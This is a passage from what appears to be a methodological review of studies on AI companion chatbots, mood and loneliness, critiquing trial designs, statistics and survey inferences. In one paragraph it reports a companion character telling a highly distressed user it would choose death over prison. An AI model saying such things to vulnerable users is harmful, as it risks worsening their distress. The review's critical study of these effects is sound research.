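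The trial by Kirk and colleagues has the best data for estimating inertia (φ). Participants had to chat every weekday, so the ratings don't depend on who was upset enough to open an app. An analyst could estimate φ from the ratings before each chat, leaving out weekends, and compare the warm versions with the cold ones. A rough calculation suggests that the trial could detect a difference in φ of about 0.04. The smallest detectable difference is about 0.06 for comparing topics in the trial by Fang and colleagues, and about 0.10 for the trial by Zhao and colleagues. These calculations assume that people differ in φ about as much as the adults in the overnight study did, and that participants answered most of the questions.

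The same ratings could help show whether the lift from a chat lasts until the next day:

before(t+1) − μ = φ(before(t) − μ) + κ(after(t) − before(t)) + error

Here "before" and "after" are a person's mood ratings around the chat on day t, and μ is their usual level before a chat. If κ is 0, the lift has gone by the next day's chat. If κ equals φ, the lift lasts as well as any other change in mood. But nobody randomised who felt a lift, so something else could have caused both the lift and a better mood the next day.

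Comparing the randomised groups avoids that problem but needs even more people. The warm versions raised mood by 2.5 points just after a chat. In the overnight study, 19% of negative affect carried over from evening to morning. If the same share of the mood increase carried over, the difference the next day would be about 0.5 points. The interval around the 2.5 points runs from 1.4 to 3.7, so even this trial would probably be too imprecise to detect such a small difference.

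The daily reports in the trial by Zhao and colleagues cover the days just after people lost access to AI. They could show whether mood dipped at first and then recovered, which an average over the two weeks would hide.

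## Studies of people who already use companions, over two weeks and a year

Most of the trials in the previous section gave a chatbot to people who had not asked for one. People who have chosen to use a companion app are probably the ones it affects most. Studies of these users have found that mood rises during a chat, and that people who turn to chatbots for company tend to be lonelier months later. But none of these studies assigned chatbot use at random, so they can't show whether the chatbot caused either result.

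### Two weeks with role-play characters

*Beyond Her* comes closest to an experience-sampling study of companion use. The researchers recruited 102 adults in Australia who already used role-play companions, and built a platform that imitated Character.AI, with GPT-4.1 playing copies of popular characters. For seven days, participants talked to a character of their choice for about ten minutes a day. They rated their mood with an emoji when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They then went seven days without the platform. On days 0, 7 and 14, they completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on depressive symptoms.

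An algorithm sorted participants into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The researchers then looked for trends in each group using the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every reading with every later one. Its statistic, τ, is the share of pairs that rise minus the share that fall. In the table, an asterisk marks a trend with a p-value below 0.05.

| Group | People | Mood within a session | Depression, days 0–7 | Depression, days 7–14 | Depression, days 0–14 |
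|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low on all three | 57 | 0.14* | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Mild distress | 10 | 0.28* | −0.43* | 0.17 | −0.34* |
| High on all three | 23 | 0.09* | −0.21* | 0.08 | −0.34* |

Mood rose during sessions in all four groups, significantly in three. There was no control group, so it's hard to attribute the rise to the characters. Ten minutes with a game might have improved mood as much, and people who log in feeling low tend to feel better soon anyway.

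The researchers also compared types of character. Mentors and supportive friends raised mood in every group, by 0.25 to 0.75 points. Mood fell only among the most distressed users who talked to a romantic companion, and that drop of 0.12 points was not significant. Participants picked their own characters, and one of 16 users interviewed separately described choosing a character to match a low mood. The differences between characters may therefore partly reflect how people felt when they chose them.

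### Did depression rebound afterwards?

The researchers conclude that companions can bring short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration. Their main evidence for deterioration after use is a rise in the mild-distress group's depression scores between days 7 and 14, which they report as significant (Z = 1.05, p = 0.040). But a Z of 1.05 gives a p-value of about 0.29, not 0.040.

A Z of 2.05 would give a p-value of 0.040, so the 1.05 could be a typing error. But the appendix also gives 1.05, and that value fits the reported τ of 0.174. Z is about six times τ in the same group's other two tests, and also here if Z is 1.05, but a Z of 2.05 would be nearly 12 times τ. The rise is therefore probably not significant.

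Even if the rise was real, the group's depression scores after a week without the companion were still lower than on day 0 (p = 0.036). The standard PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks, so the answers on day 14 reflect the week with the companion as well as the week without it.

The fall in depression during the first week is also weak evidence of a benefit. It appeared only in the two groups that started with raised depression scores, and the researchers had used those scores to form the groups, so regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The statistical test is also poorly suited to these data. The figures for the mild-distress group are consistent with an analysis that treated 20 scores as a single sequence, ignoring that each person supplied two of them.

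### The anxious group's week

In the mainly anxious group, mood fell between day 1 and day 6 (τ = −0.87, p = 0.024). The test compared the group's average mood on each pair of days, and the later day was lower in 14 of the 15 pairs. But mood rose on day 7, and the decline over the whole week was not significant (p = 0.071).

The appendix lists 41 tests of this kind, covering different runs of days in the four groups. Two were significant, which is about what we would expect by chance, and both were for the same decline in the same 12 people. The decline may be real, but a new study would have to test it over a period chosen in advance.

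The researchers also describe the emotions of the three vulnerable groups as more volatile. They based this on the groups' daily averages and did not calculate anyone's variability or instability. A smaller group's average fluctuates more because individual ups and downs cancel out less. Even if everyone's mood were equally steady, random movement in the daily average would be about 2.4 times as large in the mild-distress group, which had 10 people, as in the low-distress group, which had 57.

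The seven login ratings are far too few to estimate inertia. If the true φ were 0.3, the average estimate would be about zero, according to the bias formula from Krone and colleagues.

All 21 mood ratings also came from the start, middle or end of a chat, so they can't show how anyone felt that evening or the next morning. One interviewee felt "relieved and comforted" during chats but noticed afterwards that they would rather talk to the character than to people, and felt bad about it. The ratings would have recorded only the relief. Quan's much smaller study of PAIR also included morning check-ins and evening reflections.

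Mood during a chat can also be a poor guide to whether the chat was safe. In one published example, a user's rating dropped from 5 to 3 when a character turned down a sexual request. In another, a character told a user from the most distressed group that it would choose death over prison, and the user's rating stayed at 4. Optimising for mood at the end of a chat would penalise the refusal but not the remark about death.

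### Whether a research chatbot can stand in for someone's own

Participants in the two-week study talked to a copy of a companion rather than the one they already knew. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tested how much this matters. They recruited Replika and Character.AI users to chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot that had no designed personality. After each chat, participants answered the same questions about the chatbot that they had answered about their own companion.

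At first, participants saw the study chatbot and their own companions quite differently. From the third week, their views of the chatbot began to converge on their views of their companions. Of the 110 people who started, 84 were left by the fourth week. Those who disliked the chatbot may have left first, which would also make the remaining answers converge.

If the convergence is real, researchers can study companionship without access to a company's data, but they need to run their chatbot for longer than a week. The seven days in *Beyond Her* may mostly show how people react to a new companion. Hwang and colleagues measured attachment, dependence and people's perceptions of the chatbot, but not mood.

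### Character.AI users at one point in time

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI. About 12% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using the app. They had lower well-being than other users, and the published figures imply a gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

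Across the whole sample, people who used the app more intensely tended to have higher well-being. However, the intensity scale measures not only time spent on the app but also whether people are proud to tell others they use it, and happy people may be more likely to say they are.

The researchers report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intense users. In their model, each extra unit of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being among people who mainly wanted something other than company, but with almost no difference (0.30 − 0.31) among people who mainly wanted company. The model therefore doesn't show that people who use the app intensively for company are the unhappiest of all.

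By contrast, among people who mainly wanted company, those more willing to confide in chatbots had lower well-being, by about 0.30 points per unit of self-disclosure. But only about 130 people gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, the difference was not significant.

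Some users may also have confided in a chatbot because they were already unhappy. In the chats that some participants donated, 61% of the most revealing conversations dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts.

Stanford's article about the study overstates the findings. *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that people with few offline ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but a single survey can't show whether anyone felt lonelier afterwards. The article also links intense use among people with small social networks to poor well-being. In the paper's model, intense use was associated with higher well-being, especially among people with smaller networks. People with small networks had lower well-being overall and were more likely to seek companionship, but the paper found no evidence that companionship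 use was more strongly linked to low well-being among them than among other users.

The association with loneliness also reverses in some populations. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed people in Guangzhou and found that those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. Among those users, people who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. This was also a single survey, so it can't show that the AI helped.

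### The same kind of users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later, when 439 responded. This study's sample probably overlaps with the first study's, because the same team recruited both from Character.AI users on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The team also asked many of the same questions in both studies. The second study's baseline results are therefore not independent support for the first study.

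Chatbot use was fairly persistent. People who used the app more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and confided in it more. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the share whose descriptions of the relationship suggested companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

Companion use at the start of the study had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, although the paper's subtitle states that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". The link was indirect, through use at follow-up. People who were one standard deviation above average in intensity of use at the start were 0.42 standard deviations above average a year later. Each standard deviation of intensity at follow-up was associated with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for well-being at the start. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of only 0.03 standard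 deviations.

The second step compares use and well-being in the same survey, so it can't show whether heavy use lowered well-being during the year or a bad year led to heavy use. The researchers checked their result by simulating use at times between the two surveys. The more the simulated use resembled use at the start, the weaker its link with later well-being became. We would expect this if low well-being at follow-up led people to use the app more, but also if only recent use affected well-being.

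Zhang and colleagues propose that companions displace time with people. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person time only in that survey, so they can't tell whether heavier users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer of them.

Almost 60% of the original participants had left Prolific by the time of the second survey. Happier people and more intense users were less likely to take part again. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the published averages for life satisfaction are not directly comparable. The average was 4.99 out of 7 for all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 for the 439 who returned for the second, and some of the apparent fall comes from the loss of happier participants.

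### A year in four countries

The other year-long study included people who didn't use chatbots for company, and it surveyed participants more often. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (*Psychological Science*, 2026), followed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026) gives the details in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, 26–30% had used a chatbot socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

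People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, and those who reported more social use tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. The researchers adjusted for major life events such as a breakup or a move.

Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how stable the two measures are. A few months of chatbot use might change how isolated someone feels without changing how they see their social life as a whole.

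That is plausible, but the broader measure may have missed a small effect, or the single-question result may be due to chance. A significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on the other don't establish that chatbots affect isolation more than connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger because it appeared with both measures.

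### What surveys months apart can show

Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show the order of events. But something else may still have caused both the earlier chatbot use and the later loneliness, and with two surveys it is easy to mistake a stable difference between people for an effect.

Suppose loneliness scores correlate at 0.7 from one survey to the next. Chatbot use correlates at 0.3 with loneliness in both surveys, but only because lonely people use chatbots more. An analyst predicts later loneliness from earlier use, with an adjustment for earlier loneliness. The standardised coefficient for chatbot use will be:

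(0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.10

The chatbot has no effect here, but the coefficient isn't zero because a single loneliness score is an imperfect measure of someone's usual loneliness, and their chatbot use adds information about that usual level. This false effect is larger than any link between chatbot use and well-being in the two-wave study's main analysis.

A model that separates people's usual levels from their temporary changes can avoid this error, but it needs at least three surveys, and three may not be enough in practice. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and tried such a model, but it did not converge. In a simpler model, support from chatbots predicted lower loneliness in the last survey, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

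The gap between surveys also limits which effects they can detect. Folk and Dunn asked people about the previous four months as a whole. Someone who felt isolated in the first week, turned to a chatbot in the second and felt better by the third would report both isolation and chatbot use in the same survey. Researchers could not tell from those answers which came first or that the isolation had passed.

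Surveys this far apart can't measure emotional dynamics. Even if 90% of a bad mood carried over from each day to the next, only about 4% would remain after a month and practically nothing after four months. If scores four months apart are similar, it is because people differ in their usual level or their circumstances have lasted, not because one day's mood has persisted. Two or four readings are also too few to show how much one person's mood varies or how long it takes to recover.

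### Relief now and loneliness later

The short-term and long-term results are compatible because they concern different outcomes and timescales. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are better than nothing for someone who is starving but no substitute for a proper meal. At least two explanations fit both sets of results.

One is displacement. If Dana spent a year taking her quarrels to a companion instead of settling them, she might see less of people and feel lonelier, even though each chat brought relief. The relief would contribute to the problem by giving her a reason to go back to the chatbot. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT and became slightly less lonely partly supports this, although most of them used it for work and practical tasks.

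The other explanation doesn't require the chatbot to have any effect. Lonely people open a companion app when they feel worst, their mood lifts as it would have anyway, and a year later they are still lonelier than other people. This could account for everything in the two Character.AI studies. It accounts less easily for the finding that more chatbot use came before more isolation, even after adjustment for life events. But the list of events could not cover everything. For example, a friendship that slowly faded over eight months could have led someone to a chatbot in the first four and left them isolated in the next four.

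Both explanations may be true of different people, and which is more common may depend on what the chatbot encourages. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who talked to the AI about something unrelated. If Dana's companion had helped her work out what to say to her colleague, she might have felt the same relief that evening and settled the quarrel the next day.

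The two explanations imply different changes in the same person over time. If companions displace time with people, someone who starts using one more should later spend less time with others, and their loneliness should then rise. If lonely people just use companions more, changes in use shouldn't predict later changes in time with others or in loneliness. Testing this requires at least three surveys, each with a question about in-person contact. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies use three or more surveys, experience sampling or continuous usage logs.

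Combining these designs would take fewer prompts than sampling people's moods all year. If each survey came with a week of five randomly timed prompts a day, each participant would supply up to 35 mood ratings per survey. With several hundred people, that would be enough to estimate whether inertia changed across the group. The prompts would also record how people feel on evenings when they don't open the app, which none of these studies did.
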